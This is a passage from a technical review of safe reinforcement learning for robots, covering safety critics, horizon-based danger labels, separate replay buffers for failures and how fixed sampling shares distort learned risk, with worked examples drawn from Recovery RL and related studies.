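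The tests used simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones. In one task with a simple point-shaped robot, a learner with no protection had 12,375 violations during training and finished with an average reward of 12.6. Recovery RL reduced the violations to 408, but its reward was 1.2. The dead-end method had 236 violations and a reward of 14.1. It lost this advantage with a four-legged robot, where it had more violations than Recovery RL (706 against 546). Both safety methods had rewards of about 7.0 in that test, compared with 17.0 for the unprotected learner.

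In practice, the boundary depends on how good the recovery policy is. The critic marks a state as a dead end if that policy can't get the robot out of it, even if a better policy could. Zhang and colleagues also kept the critic and the recovery policy fixed during online training, which made learning more stable but meant that new experience could not correct the boundary.

### Horizon labels and a pessimistic critic

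Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) returned to the horizon rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, sending it 50 commands a second. The software labels a state unsafe if an event that ends the episode, such as a fall, occurs within the next H steps. A network then learns to predict the label without the recursion.

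An unsafe label is weaker evidence when the fall is many steps away, because the robot may still have been stable at that point and made its mistake later. Ju and colleagues therefore multiply the weight of an unsafe example by 0.95 for every step between the state and the violation, so an example 25 steps before the fall has a weight of 0.28. Safe examples always have a weight of 1. Two other training terms keep the critic's output usable for control. One discourages sudden drops in predicted safety during safe stretches and rises during unsafe ones, and the other discourages large changes in the prediction when the state changes only slightly.

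They train five such critics from different random starting points and combine their estimates using conditional value at risk, a pessimistic measure that averages only the worst results, here the lowest 40 percent, or two critics out of five. If the critics estimate the probability of staying safe at 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.7, but the average of the lowest two is 0.4. Disagreement among the critics is also a sign that the robot is in a situation the training data barely cover.

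Safe and unsafe transitions go to separate buffers, and each minibatch takes 20 percent of its examples from the safe buffer and 80 percent from the unsafe one. This keeps old falls in the critic's training even when the improved policy rarely falls. During and after training, a filter uses the critic to slightly correct the robot's actions.

Tests of the complete system covered flat and uneven ground, with random errors in the commands and sudden pushes as disturbances. As the command errors became more frequent, a standard policy without a filter soon failed in almost every episode, while the robot with the new critic still completed a large share of them. It also outperformed a policy with an existing type of learned filter that looks only one step ahead. These comparisons test the labels, the critic, the filter and the changes to the policy's training together, so they can't show how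 much the labels contributed.

A separate experiment varied only the horizon, with H set to 1, 10, 25 and 50. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second. With H = 1, the critic often detected danger too late under strong disturbances. With H = 50, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, so the filter intervened more and the robot earned less reward and, in some conditions, failed more often. Half a second suits this robot at this speed, but a heavier or faster robot may need longer to recover. The paper's list of settings gives H = 5, so it is unclear which horizon the main comparisons used.

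Ju and colleagues also trained a predictor with labels in the style of *SafeFall*. It treated the first two thirds of an episode as safe and the last 0.1 seconds as falling, and ignored everything in between. For the ledge walk, that would make steps 1 to 66 safe and only steps 99 and 100 dangerous. In the results below, a missed danger is an unsafe episode that the predictor classified as safe. (The paper calls this a "false positive", because it treats "safe" as the positive result.)

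| Under pushes | Ground | Ju and colleagues | *SafeFall*-style labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Missed dangers | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before failure | Flat | 0.60 s | 0.24 s |
| Average warning before failure | Uneven | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

The new critic missed fewer dangers and gave earlier warnings, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. When each predictor controlled the same type of filter, the robots performed similarly under command errors, but did better with the new critic under pushes. The original SafeFall switches to a policy that softens the fall, so it can work with a later warning. The paper also reports an accuracy of only about 62 percent for both predictors on flat ground, which doesn't fit such low error rates, so the percentages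 are more useful for comparing the two predictors than as absolute values.

All of this took place in simulation. Ju and colleagues propose further training the critic on data from a real robot as future work.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

If the software misses a danger, it stores the dangerous step with the safe examples, and a learner that trains on them will treat the step as harmless. The robot is then likely to repeat it, and a later fall may correct the error. False alarms can last longer, because a robot that avoids a place collects no data there that could show it is safe.

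Mani and colleagues saw this in a simulated island where a learner had to reach a goal without stepping into the water. Early penalties made it rate all its actions as poor, even far from the water, and it ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When they gave another learner the true distance to the nearest water, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

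Even a low rate of false alarms can fill a danger buffer mostly with safe transitions, because they are so much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 out of 20,000 transitions are dangerous, and a critic catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. The danger buffer then receives 90 dangerous transitions and 995 safe ones, so more than nine tenths of its contents are safe.

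How much reward the robot loses depends on how often its task takes it into marked states. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in marked states, and the penalty for such a state is λ, the average reward per step falls by at most λ × ε. With a penalty of 0.5 and one step in 100 in marked states, the loss is at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is therefore small for a robot that doesn't need to go near the ledge, but it could be large for one that has to inspect the ledge, because that robot would spend most of its time in marked states.

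A critic can also be wrong because its buffer lacks the actions it has to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes critics trained only on data from a policy devoted to safety. If the task is to move a bag, such a policy may never grasp it, so the critic has hardly any data on what happens when the robot drags the bag across the table. The same can happen if designers train the safety critic only on the recovery policy's buffer. The critic would learn how well the recovery policy avoids the ledge but little about the steps the task policy proposes there.

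### Labels that go stale

The label for step 100 stays correct when the policy changes, because the robot did fall. Step 81 also remains outside the safe set unless the designers move the border. But labels from the horizon rule or a safety critic can become outdated, because they depend on what the policy did next.

Suppose the policy in the three-step example improves, so that at the edge it steps forward one time in ten instead of half the time. The risk of stepping forward from two steps back falls from 0.29 to 0.06, although the ledge hasn't changed. A change in policy can also raise the risk. A policy that has learned to run faster may go over the edge from a spot where the earlier, slower policy always stopped, and the old records would still list that spot as safe.

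Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that a critic trained on all past data became too pessimistic. It rated even a careful action as dangerous if an early, nearly random policy had followed it with a reckless one. The critic needed both varied examples of danger and examples of how the current, safer policy behaves. They therefore trained it on a small extra buffer of new episodes from the latest policy, collected while the critic restricted the policy's actions. They did this in a practice phase where failures were tolerable. On a physical robot, ten extra walks of 100 steps for every 1,000 steps of ordinary training would double the operating time, and any of those walks could end in a fall.

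Mani and colleagues describe the same dilemma and settle for keeping recent data by deleting the oldest records first. This takes no robot time, but it also deletes the rare falls that Lipton's and Ju's groups preserve in a separate buffer. Designers can avoid some of this conflict by keeping the old transition and recalculating its label.

With a critic, recalculating the danger of a stored transition can take only computing time. Srinivasan and colleagues take the next action a′ from the record, so the old policy's behaviour stays in the estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead use the action the current policy would take in the stored next state, so the same record gives an updated estimate each time the software uses it. If the threshold decides which buffer a transition belongs to, the software also has to re-evaluate stored transitions from time to time and move those that have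 crossed it. The new label is still an estimate, and it is least reliable if the current policy would take an action that the robot has never tried in that state.

A horizon label can't be recalculated for a new policy from the record, because the record contains only what happened under the old one. Relabeling a state requires returning the robot to it and running the new policy for H steps. A simulator can do this thousands of times, but it models friction and contact with some error. On the physical robot, showing with 95 percent confidence that the new policy falls less than 5 percent of the time from a single state would take 59 trials without a fall. Every trial would have to start close to the ledge at the original speed.

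## Replaying safe and dangerous experience in set proportions

Designers have to choose how long to keep each transition the software labels as dangerous and how often the robot trains on it. A second buffer lets them make both choices separately for safe and dangerous experience, even if a single learner trains on both. But a learner that trains on failures more often than they happen can overestimate how likely they are.

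### How learners forget their failures

If the software deletes the oldest transitions first, a smaller buffer loses old falls sooner. At 20 steps a second, a buffer of 30,000 transitions covers 25 minutes, so it contains no falls once the robot has avoided the ledge for that long.

The policy doesn't get worse at that moment, because the network's weights still reflect the earlier falls. But later updates change the same weights to fit new data. This loss of earlier learning is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated it with a simple game in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs, but a player who goes past 1 falls off. A good policy needs only a threshold above which the player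 always goes left. A deep Q-network (DQN), the type of learner Mnih and colleagues trained on Atari games, soon found a good policy. With further training, it collapsed into moving right from every position and fell off again. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the DQN settled at a constant rate of failures.

Lipton and colleagues argue that a larger penalty wouldn't help, because it has no effect once the buffer has lost the transitions that carry it. A larger buffer only delays the problem. Even if the robot keeps every transition and samples them with equal probability, falls become an ever smaller part of its memory. If it fell ten times in its first 20,000 steps and never again, then after a million steps only about one in 3,100 minibatches of 32 transitions would contain a fall.

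Learners can forget useful skills in the same way. In *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) trained a learner to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum. The buffer held the latest 10,000 transitions, or 50 episodes, and they gradually reduced random exploration, as designers of a fragile robot would. After 100 episodes the learner could swing the pendulum up in both directions. It then favoured one direction, the buffer filled with those swings, and by episode 390 the learner could no longer swing up in the other direction. The preferred direction later changed several times, and by episode 507 the policy could no longer balance the pendulum.

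A learner that kept all its experience and used prioritised replay avoided most of this instability. But on a second task, positioning a steel ball with four electromagnets, the same method did clearly worse than equal sampling from recent data. The magnetic forces change sharply with position, so the critic has to be very accurate where the ball goes, and de Bruin and colleagues suspect that fitting all the old data reduces accuracy there. Larger networks didn't solve the problem. The two methods differed in both which experience they kept and how they sampled it, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

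A separate buffer for violations is a compromise between these extremes. It keeps the few falls and discards old experience of ordinary walking. Old experience seems to do little harm just by being old, at least in these two simulated tasks. When de Bruin and colleagues kept artificial transitions in the buffer for a long time, it made no visible difference on the ball task. On the pendulum task, it did harm only when the old transitions combined states from an earlier policy with random actions.

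The same group had tried another compromise two years earlier. *Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Through Distribution-based Experience Retention* (De Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2016) kept training data whose distribution fell between what the current policy produces and even coverage of all states and actions. Measuring that coverage took too much computation for anything but small problems, so in 2018 they proposed simpler rules. One favors keeping transitions in which the robot departed furthest from its policy, because exploration on hardware is costly and the robot may not be able to repeat it. Another favors deleting transitions that the critic already predicts well, so a fall that the critic has learned to predict would be an early candidate for deletion. They warn that the learner can't recover deleted transitions if the critic later gets worse.

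### How often a minibatch contains a failure

The second choice is how often the learner sees each kind of experience. Designers usually draw a fixed share r of every minibatch from the unsafe buffer. With r = 0.5, 16 of the 32 transitions in a minibatch are falls, even if the unsafe buffer contains only ten. Each of those ten falls then appears 1.6 times per minibatch on average. If the learner sampled equally from 20,000 stored transitions, each fall would appear about once in 625 minibatches, so the fixed share replays it 1,000 times as often. De Bruin and colleagues point out that a learner may overfit to experience it replays this often. It could associate danger with details of those ten falls, such as the exact spot on the ledge. Ju and colleagues use an 80 percent share for their safety critic, while some systems with backup controllers vary the share with the robot's state.

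Designers could instead store all transitions in one memory and label each as safe or unsafe. If the memory reserves as much space for each label as its separate buffer would have, deletes the oldest transition within each label and draws a share r of each minibatch from the unsafe ones, every possible minibatch has the same probability as with two buffers. Any benefit therefore comes from the rules for deletion and sampling, which two buffers make easy to program.

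Prioritised replay is the best-known alternative with a single buffer. In the version that de Bruin and colleagues describe, the software ranks transitions by the size of the critic's error and draws each one with a probability roughly proportional to

(1 / rank)^0.7

The top transition is therefore about 126 times as likely to appear as the one at rank 1,000. The software updates a transition's error only when it trains on that transition. If the critic predicted a fall well last time, the fall stays low in the ranking even if later training has made the critic wrong about it. A fixed share avoids this weakness because falls appear in every minibatch, however well the critic predicts them. However, prioritised replay needs no labels and also picks out surprising transitions that aren't dangerous.

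Replaying failures often may not be enough to stop a learner from repeating them. Lipton and colleagues sampled catastrophic states more often in their two simple test problems, but the learner did no better than an ordinary DQN. They concluded that the learner apparently needs the idea of a danger zone.

In the researchers' own method, intrinsic fear, the task learner still samples from an ordinary buffer. The danger and safe buffers train only the network that predicts catastrophes, and each supplies half of every minibatch. The prediction, multiplied by a factor, then lowers the task learner's values. In the hill game, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the results varied until the researchers widened the danger zone. On successful runs, the network often gave predictions of 0.1 to 0.5, and the researchers suspect that this gradual warning helped.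 Intrinsic fear also raised scores in three Atari games, but in one of them, *Seaquest*, the learner lost lives about as often as before. All these experiments were in simulation, and they tested the labels, buffers and penalty together.

### How a fixed share distorts the estimated risk

Drawing failures more often changes how likely they appear. The following derivation is the author's own and does not come from a published paper.

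Suppose that a fraction p of all stored transitions are violations, that the software divides them by outcome, and that a share r of each minibatch comes from the violation buffer. Compared with equal sampling, this multiplies the frequency of every violation by r/p and that of every safe transition by (1 − r)/(1 − p). Now take one action in one state that leads to a violation with probability q. Its good and bad outcomes are in different buffers, so the learner sees bad and good outcomes in the ratio

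q × r/p to (1 − q) × (1 − r)/(1 − p)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so this means

learned odds = true odds × [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − p)/p]

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.5, the factor is 99. An action with a true risk of 0.001 has odds of about 0.001, which the sampling raises to 0.099. The learned risk is then 0.09, or 90 times the true risk.

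This can reverse a decision. Suppose the robot chooses once between a fast route, worth 1 if it arrives and −10 if it crashes, and a safe route that is always worth 0.5. With a crash risk of 0.001, the true value of the fast route is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.989. The learner estimates it as 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 10, or about 0.008 using unrounded probabilities, and chooses the safe route. With equal sampling, the designers would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 to about 990 to get the same value.

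This hidden penalty, unlike an explicit one, changes as the robot learns. When violations become rarer, p falls and the factor rises. In the table, r is 0.5 and the true risk of the fast route stays at 0.001.

| Violations among stored transitions (p) | Factor on the odds | Learned risk | Learned value of the fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.019 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
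| 0.001 | 999 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 0.91 | −9.0 |

The robot takes the fast route only in the first row. It becomes more cautious as its overall safety record improves, even though the route hasn't changed. With r = 0.5, any action as risky as the average stored step appears to have a 50% chance of leading to danger.

Designers can remove the distortion by multiplying each transition's effect on the update by a weight:

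- violations: p/r
- safe transitions: (1 − p)/(1 − r)

In the first example, the weights are 0.02 and 1.98. These are the usual importance-sampling weights, which divide a transition's probability under equal sampling by its actual probability. Prioritised replay needs them too, because rare outcomes are surprising, so the learner draws them too often. De Bruin and colleagues follow the original method and raise the weights to a power β, which grows from 0.5 to 1 during training. With β = 0.5, the factor of 99 shrinks only to about 10, so early in training the learner would still estimate a risk of 0.001 as about 0.01.

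Full correction also removes most of the extra emphasis on danger. With ten falls in 20,000 steps and r = 0.5, every minibatch contains 16 falls, each with a weight of 0.001. Their total weight is 0.016, the same as the average number of falls in a minibatch with equal sampling. The falls now have a small effect on every update instead of a large effect on about one update in 60. This makes learning steadier, and the second buffer still protects the falls from deletion. But designers who want the robot to be more cautious than the true risks justify have to add that caution elsewhere, for example in the penalty or in the limit on violations.

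A network that only has to rank states by danger, such as Lipton's danger network, does not need the correction as long as nobody reads its output as a probability. If 5 percent of the stored states are danger states and the network draws half its training examples from them, it will rate a state that leads to a catastrophe 1 percent of the time at about 16 percent. Multiplying that by the factor of 0.5 that Lipton et al. used in the Atari games gives a penalty of 0.08, when the true risk would justify 0.005.

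### Divisions that leave the risk intact

The distortion arises because the good and bad outcomes of the same action end up in different buffers. Dividing experience by state keeps them together. Suppose the robot takes 50 steps on a slippery strip beyond the safe border and slips once. All 50 transitions go to the buffer for unsafe ground. If the learner draws from that buffer ten times as often, the slip and the 49 good steps all appear ten times as often, so the estimated risk remains one in 50. De Bruin and colleagues state that, in general, designers can change the sampling without correction as long as the samples still accurately represent how the environment responds and what it rewards.

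The software has to sort transitions by the state in which the step began. If it sorts them by the state in which the step ended, a step from safe ground goes to one buffer when the robot stays on its feet and to another when it slides across the border, so the division again depends on the outcome. The horizon rule has the same problem, because it marks a step only if a fall followed. Sorting by a safety critic's estimate for the state and action avoids this problem, as long as the software applies the same version of the critic to all transitions.

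Dividing experience by state does affect where a neural network's estimates are accurate. More training near the ledge improves them there and may worsen them elsewhere. This can be worthwhile if errors near the ledge do more harm.

The distortion also disappears if an action always has the same result in a given state. The true risk is then either 0 or 1, and multiplying odds of zero or infinity by a positive factor doesn't change them. But the result has to be predictable from what the robot observes. If the robot can't sense whether the ground is wet, the same observation and action will sometimes lead to a fall and sometimes not, even if physics fully determines the outcome. Training a network on one state also changes its predictions for similar states. If every step within two centimetres of the edge ends in a fall and every step from four centimetres is safe, heavy replay of the falls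 can move the learned boundary further from the edge.

Deleting safe experience sooner than dangerous experience can distort the estimated risk, even with careful sampling. Suppose the robot crosses a slippery patch 1,000 times in its first hour, falls once and then avoids the patch. If the safe buffer holds 30,000 steps, new steps will have replaced all 999 safe crossings 25 minutes later, but the violation buffer will still contain the fall. Every crossing left in the stored data then ends in a fall. Reweighting can't correct this because no safe crossings remain, and the robot won't collect new ones while it avoids the patch.

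One remedy is reservoir sampling, which de Bruin and colleagues describe as an alternative to deleting the oldest data. It replaces transitions at random so that every transition so far has the same chance of being in the buffer. Used alone, it loses rare events. After ten hours, a reservoir of 30,000 holds one in 24 of the robot's transitions, and there is a 65 percent chance that it holds none of ten early falls. Designers could keep every fall and use a reservoir only for the safe transitions. The correcting weights above then work if p is the share of violations in the robot's whole history, which two counters can track. This combination follows from the derivation, but none of the experiments described here tests it.

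### Distorting the risk on purpose

The cautious replay method of Szlak and Shamir uses this kind of bias deliberately. They keep a single memory, and half of all updates replay a stored transition. The probability of replaying one with reward r (here the reward, not the buffer share) is roughly proportional to

variance of the rewards for that state and action × e^(−βr)

With their setting of β = 5, the worst result so far for an action accounts for almost all of its replays.

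In the first grid world, the short route to the goal included steps that gave a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.6 and −100 otherwise, an average of 20. Ordinary Q-learning took this route. If one such step accounted for nearly all the variance, half the updates for that step would use real outcomes and half would use −100, so its average reward would appear to be −40. The learner with biased replay took a longer route around these steps. The second grid had a cliff beside the shortest path, and every move had a 10 percent chance of going in a random direction. Q-learning took the path along the edge, while the learner with biased replay stayed farther from the cliff.

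They also tested two older cautious methods on the same grids. One gives bad surprises more weight than good ones. It found a safe route in the first grid but not beside the cliff, where it either walked along the edge or jumped off immediately. The other plans for the worst case. It succeeded at the cliff but failed in the first grid, where movement was predictable and only the rewards varied. Biased replay worked in both, which suggests it adapts better to different sources of risk, though results from two small grids are weak evidence.

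This bias is more selective than a fixed share from a violation buffer, because it hardly affects actions with steady rewards. It also settles as data accumulate, since the variances and worst outcomes approach fixed values, whereas a fixed share keeps changing the learned risk for as long as p changes. However, the proof that the replay probabilities settle requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state forever, which for the ledge robot would mean repeatedly walking off the edge.

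### Two buffers in highway driving

Researchers at Ford applied the idea to a simulated car. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learner on a three-lane loop with up to 30 other cars nearby. Once a second it chose among 12 combinations of speed and lane commands. A fixed rule checked each choice and required

gap − 3 seconds × closing speed > 15 metres

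If an action failed the check, the software replaced it with a safer one where possible. It also stored the rejected action in a collision buffer with the reward for a crash, although the car never carried it out. Real collisions went to the same buffer, and all other transitions to a safe buffer. One decision could therefore produce two records, one of the rejected action and one of its replacement.

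This method provides examples of danger without crashes. For rejected actions, it also avoids the distortion from sampling, because the rule always gives the same result for the same action in the same state. The label can still be wrong. Suppose the car is 28 metres behind a slower one and closing at 5 metres a second, and the learner proposes to accelerate. The rule rejects this, since 28 − 15 is only 13, and the software records a crash. But even at the simulator's full acceleration, the cars wouldn't touch for more than three seconds, and the learner could brake at the next decision. The learner treats the recorded crash as real, and because the car never carries out the action in that situation, no later experience corrects the record.

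Over 200 training runs, two buffers gave a "marginally better policy" than prioritised replay. Nageshrao and colleagues suggest that the clear separation of safe and unsafe transitions may explain this. The result shows that a simple split can compete with a more complicated method, but they didn't test a single buffer with equal sampling, so it's unclear how much the split adds to ordinary replay. They also don't state what share of each minibatch came from the collision buffer. The safety check made a much larger difference. Without it, the learner never found a decent policy and always ended up colliding.

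They also let the car keep learning after the main training. Each new rejection went into the collision buffer, and the network trained on it at a lower learning rate. Over 30,000 further episodes, the number of rejections fell for this car but stayed constant for one that had stopped learning. The learning car's rejections never reached zero, which they attribute to errors in the network and to the rigidity of the rule.

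In a successor study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2019), Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues kept storing rejected actions and added a network that predicts the next few states. If any predicted state breaks the gap rule, the software stores the current step in the collision buffer with a large penalty, even though it has already stored that step in the safe buffer with its ordinary reward. The two records therefore contradict each other. The learner draws equally from both buffers, so if the collision buffer holds 1 percent of all records, the formula above implies that the collision record gets 99 percent of the influence on that step's value. An incorrect prediction would then almost entirely override what the car experienced.

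The car had significantly fewer collisions with the prediction network than with the fixed rule alone. Baheri (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network*, then predicted three possible futures for each step and counted the step as a collision if any of them broke the rule. Each minibatch was drawn half from one buffer and half from the other. This version had fewer collisions than the earlier one. Both papers compare ways of predicting danger, and neither varies the buffers or the share of each minibatch drawn from them. To measure the effect of the buffers, a study would have to keep the safety check and the labels the same and change only the rules for deletion and sampling.

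### Discarding failures

Some designers do the opposite and train only on successes. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to real robots. Its method, Hi-ORS, starts with π0, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robot attempts a task, a person judges whether it succeeded, and the software discards the failed attempts. The model then learns to imitate the successful ones.

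A person can take control at any time during an attempt, for example to lift a badly inserted object and try again. If the attempt then succeeds, the software keeps all of it, including the near-failure and the correction. So the robot still learns from dangerous states, but only from those in attempts that eventually succeeded.

In one task, the robot had to pick up a thin moisturiser and insert it into a base. It reached 80 percent success after 1.5 hours of training, but 0 percent without human corrections, because a robot that hardly ever succeeds has almost nothing to imitate. When Lu and colleagues replaced the human judge with a learned one, success fell to 60 percent, which they attribute mainly to the learned judge wrongly accepting some failures. They ran ten trials per measurement, so 80 percent means eight successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97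 percent. Across three tasks, Hi-ORS outperformed plain imitation and two reinforcement learning methods that also used human corrections, although one of these matched its best result on the easiest task.

A robot that imitates only its successful attempts is still influenced by the failures it discards, because actions that fail more often appear less often in the remaining data. Suppose it chooses equally often between a grip that works 60 percent of the time and one that works 90 percent of the time. The better grip makes up 60 percent of the successful attempts, so the robot will favor it after one round of imitation. This effect is very weak for rare accidents. If one route fails once in 1,000 attempts and another never fails, the robot would need about 700 rounds of perfect imitation to become twice as likely to choose the second route as the first. The method also treats a dropped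 bottle and a broken arm alike, because it deletes both.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour actions with highly variable results when outcomes depend on chance. Their general method accepts attempts whose total reward exceeds a threshold, which can rise during training. If the threshold is 6, an action that gives a total reward of either 10 or −10 will sometimes pass, but one that always gives 5 never will. Their experiments used only success or failure as the reward, which prevents this particular case.

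They did not use a critic because critics tend to overestimate values when each decision covers a long sequence of movements. A learner that does use a critic has a different problem if it discards its failures. This corresponds to r = 0 in the formula above, so every action appears to have no risk. If the fast route crashes 20 percent of the time, its true value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. A critic trained only on successful runs will learn a value of 1 for that route and prefer it to the safe route, which is worth 0.5.

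The error can also spread to earlier steps. In the first ledge example, the critic gave stepping forward at the edge a value of 6 and turning aside a value of 5. If the software discards every record of a fall, nothing lowers the 6. Records of safe walks up to the edge will then move the value of the previous step towards 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, although turning aside at the edge justifies only 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The robot would keep walking to the edge and stepping off.

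## Training a separate recovery policy on dangerous experience

A single policy trained to earn reward and avoid falls gets conflicting corrections, because a change that raises one score often lowers the other. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) divides the work between a task policy, which learns only from the reward, and a recovery policy, which learns only from the safety cost. The recovery policy takes over when a safety critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky, normally before a failure occurs. Some earlier systems trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting position, whereas a recovery policy only has to retreat to nearby safe states.

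### The algorithm step by step

Designers first collect transitions that include violations. For navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper had to pull one block out from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random errors to its commands, so that it sometimes knocked blocks over. These data don't have to show how to do the task. The algorithm then runs as follows:

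1. Train the safety critic and the recovery policy on the recorded transitions.
2. Create an empty task buffer and a recovery buffer that already holds the recorded transitions.
3. Let the task policy propose an action.
4. Compare the critic's risk estimate for that action with a threshold. If the risk is no higher than the threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out an action from the recovery policy.
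5. Observe the next state, the reward and the safety cost.
6. Store the state, the *proposed* action, the next state and the reward in the task buffer.
7. Store the state, the *executed* action, the next state and the safety cost in the recovery buffer.
8. Train the task policy on the task buffer, and the recovery policy and the critic on the recovery buffer.
9. Reset the robot if the episode has ended or a violation has occurred, then return to step 3.

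Both buffers receive every step of a walk, including the harmless ones. Each buffer stores a different quantity for the step, and one stores the proposed action while the other stores the executed action, though these actions are the same on most steps.

The recovery policy comes in two versions. One is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other learns a model of how the robot moves, uses it to plan several steps ahead, and picks the plan with the lowest total risk. Both versions train two safety critics and use the higher risk estimate, which gives some protection against a critic that underestimates risk. In the experiment on a surgical robot, the discount factor was 0.55 and the threshold 0.05, so the critic could flag an action at most five steps before a violation that was certain to happen.

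### Why the two buffers record different actions

Suppose the ledge robot is at the edge, where it values stepping forward at 6 and turning aside at 5, as in the first example. The task policy proposes stepping forward, but the critic rates this as too risky, so the recovery policy steps back instead. Stepping forward earns a reward of 1, and stepping back earns 0.

| | Task buffer | Recovery buffer |
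|---|---|---|
| State | At the edge | At the edge |
| Action | Step forward (proposed) | Step back (executed) |
| Next state | One step from the edge | One step from the edge |
| Number | Reward 0 | Safety cost 0 |

Suppose the task buffer recorded the step back instead. From one step away, walking up to the edge is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the value of stepping back moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76. The value of stepping forward stays at 6, the highest at the edge, because the recovery policy always prevents that step and the buffer never records it. The task policy therefore wrongly learns that stepping off is its best option, and the robot keeps proposing it, retreating and walking back to the edge. This loop is worth only about 4.7, less than turning aside.

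When the record contains the proposed action, the first update lowers the value of stepping forward to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5.76 = 5.976. This lowers the value of walking up to the edge, and further updates lower both values. Once turning aside is the best action at the edge, walking up to it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Stepping forward then settles at 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, which is less than the 5 for turning aside, so the robot turns aside.

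The record in the task buffer is physically false, since a forward step doesn't move a robot backwards, but it correctly describes what happens when the task policy proposes that step while the recovery policy is on. Thananjeyan and colleagues treat this as a changed environment, in which every unsafe action has the effect of a recovery action.

The critic must not learn from the same record, because it would learn to rate stepping forward from the edge as harmless. Suppose it first estimates the risk of that step as 0.9, and the next state has a risk of 0.1. With a risk discount of 0.9, each false record would pull the estimate towards 0.09. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would fall below a threshold of 0.3 after 13 updates, and the robot would then be allowed to step off the edge.

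Records of proposed actions can also become outdated. If the critic was too cautious earlier, the task buffer still contains records in which a harmless step appears to have moved the robot backwards. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the changed environment shifts as the critic and the recovery policy learn, sometimes within a single episode. When they argue that ordinary learning results apply to the task policy, they assume that both stay fixed after pretraining, although their algorithm updates both.

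### Other ways to record an overruled action

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) list four options for what the software can store: the proposed action, as in Recovery RL; the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward; the executed action; or two records, one with the executed action and one with the penalised proposal. They expect the proposed action to suit on-policy learners and the executed action to suit off-policy learners.

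Their survey lists what 13 general methods store when they replace or adjust an action the policy has proposed. Six store the proposed action with a penalty, five store it without one, and only two store the executed action alone. In their own experiments on two simulated control tasks, adding a penalty improved training.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that avoids false records by storing both the proposed and the executed action in one buffer. The task critic trains on the executed action, so it learns what that action does. The policy network gets a separate penalty that grows with the square of the amount by which a proposal breaks the safety condition. In the ledge example, the critic might still value stepping forward at 6, but the penalty would steer the policy away from proposing it. The method requires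 a safety condition that the software can evaluate for any proposal, whereas Recovery RL has to learn from examples what is unsafe.

### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method in six simulated settings, with ten random seeds each. In three, a point-shaped robot had to move past obstacles or through a maze, and in a fourth it had to do so through a maze using only camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift one block without toppling any, and in one of these another arm moved in and out of the workspace. They compared Recovery RL with an unprotected learner and with five methods that train one policy for both goals.

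The score was

(successes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1)

With the better version of the recovery policy for each task, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. The planning version did much better than the simple network in the block tasks, perhaps because planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

They also used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate arms. Using images from an overhead camera, it had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the best alternative, but they ran each method only three times and compared Recovery RL with only two others, one of which was the unprotected learner.

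A ratio can hide large differences in safety. A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations gets the same score, 10, as one with 9 successes and no violations. In the separate counts, Recovery RL usually had about as many successes as the best alternative, or more, with few violations. It had fewer successes on the block task with the moving arm.

In further tests on the simpler block task, the robot rarely succeeded when the task buffer recorded executed actions, as the ledge example would suggest. Leaving out the pretraining also hurt performance badly. Performance fell much less when the critic and the recovery policy were pretrained but not updated online. For this task, then, most of the useful information about danger came from the violations that the designers had caused on purpose.

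The pretraining didn't need much data. The full set had 20,000 transitions, of which 363 were violations. Performance remained good with only 1,000 transitions but dropped clearly with fewer. If the set of 1,000 had the same proportion of violations, it contained about 18. The violations were all of one kind in one simulated scene, so a robot that can fail in many ways would probably need more.

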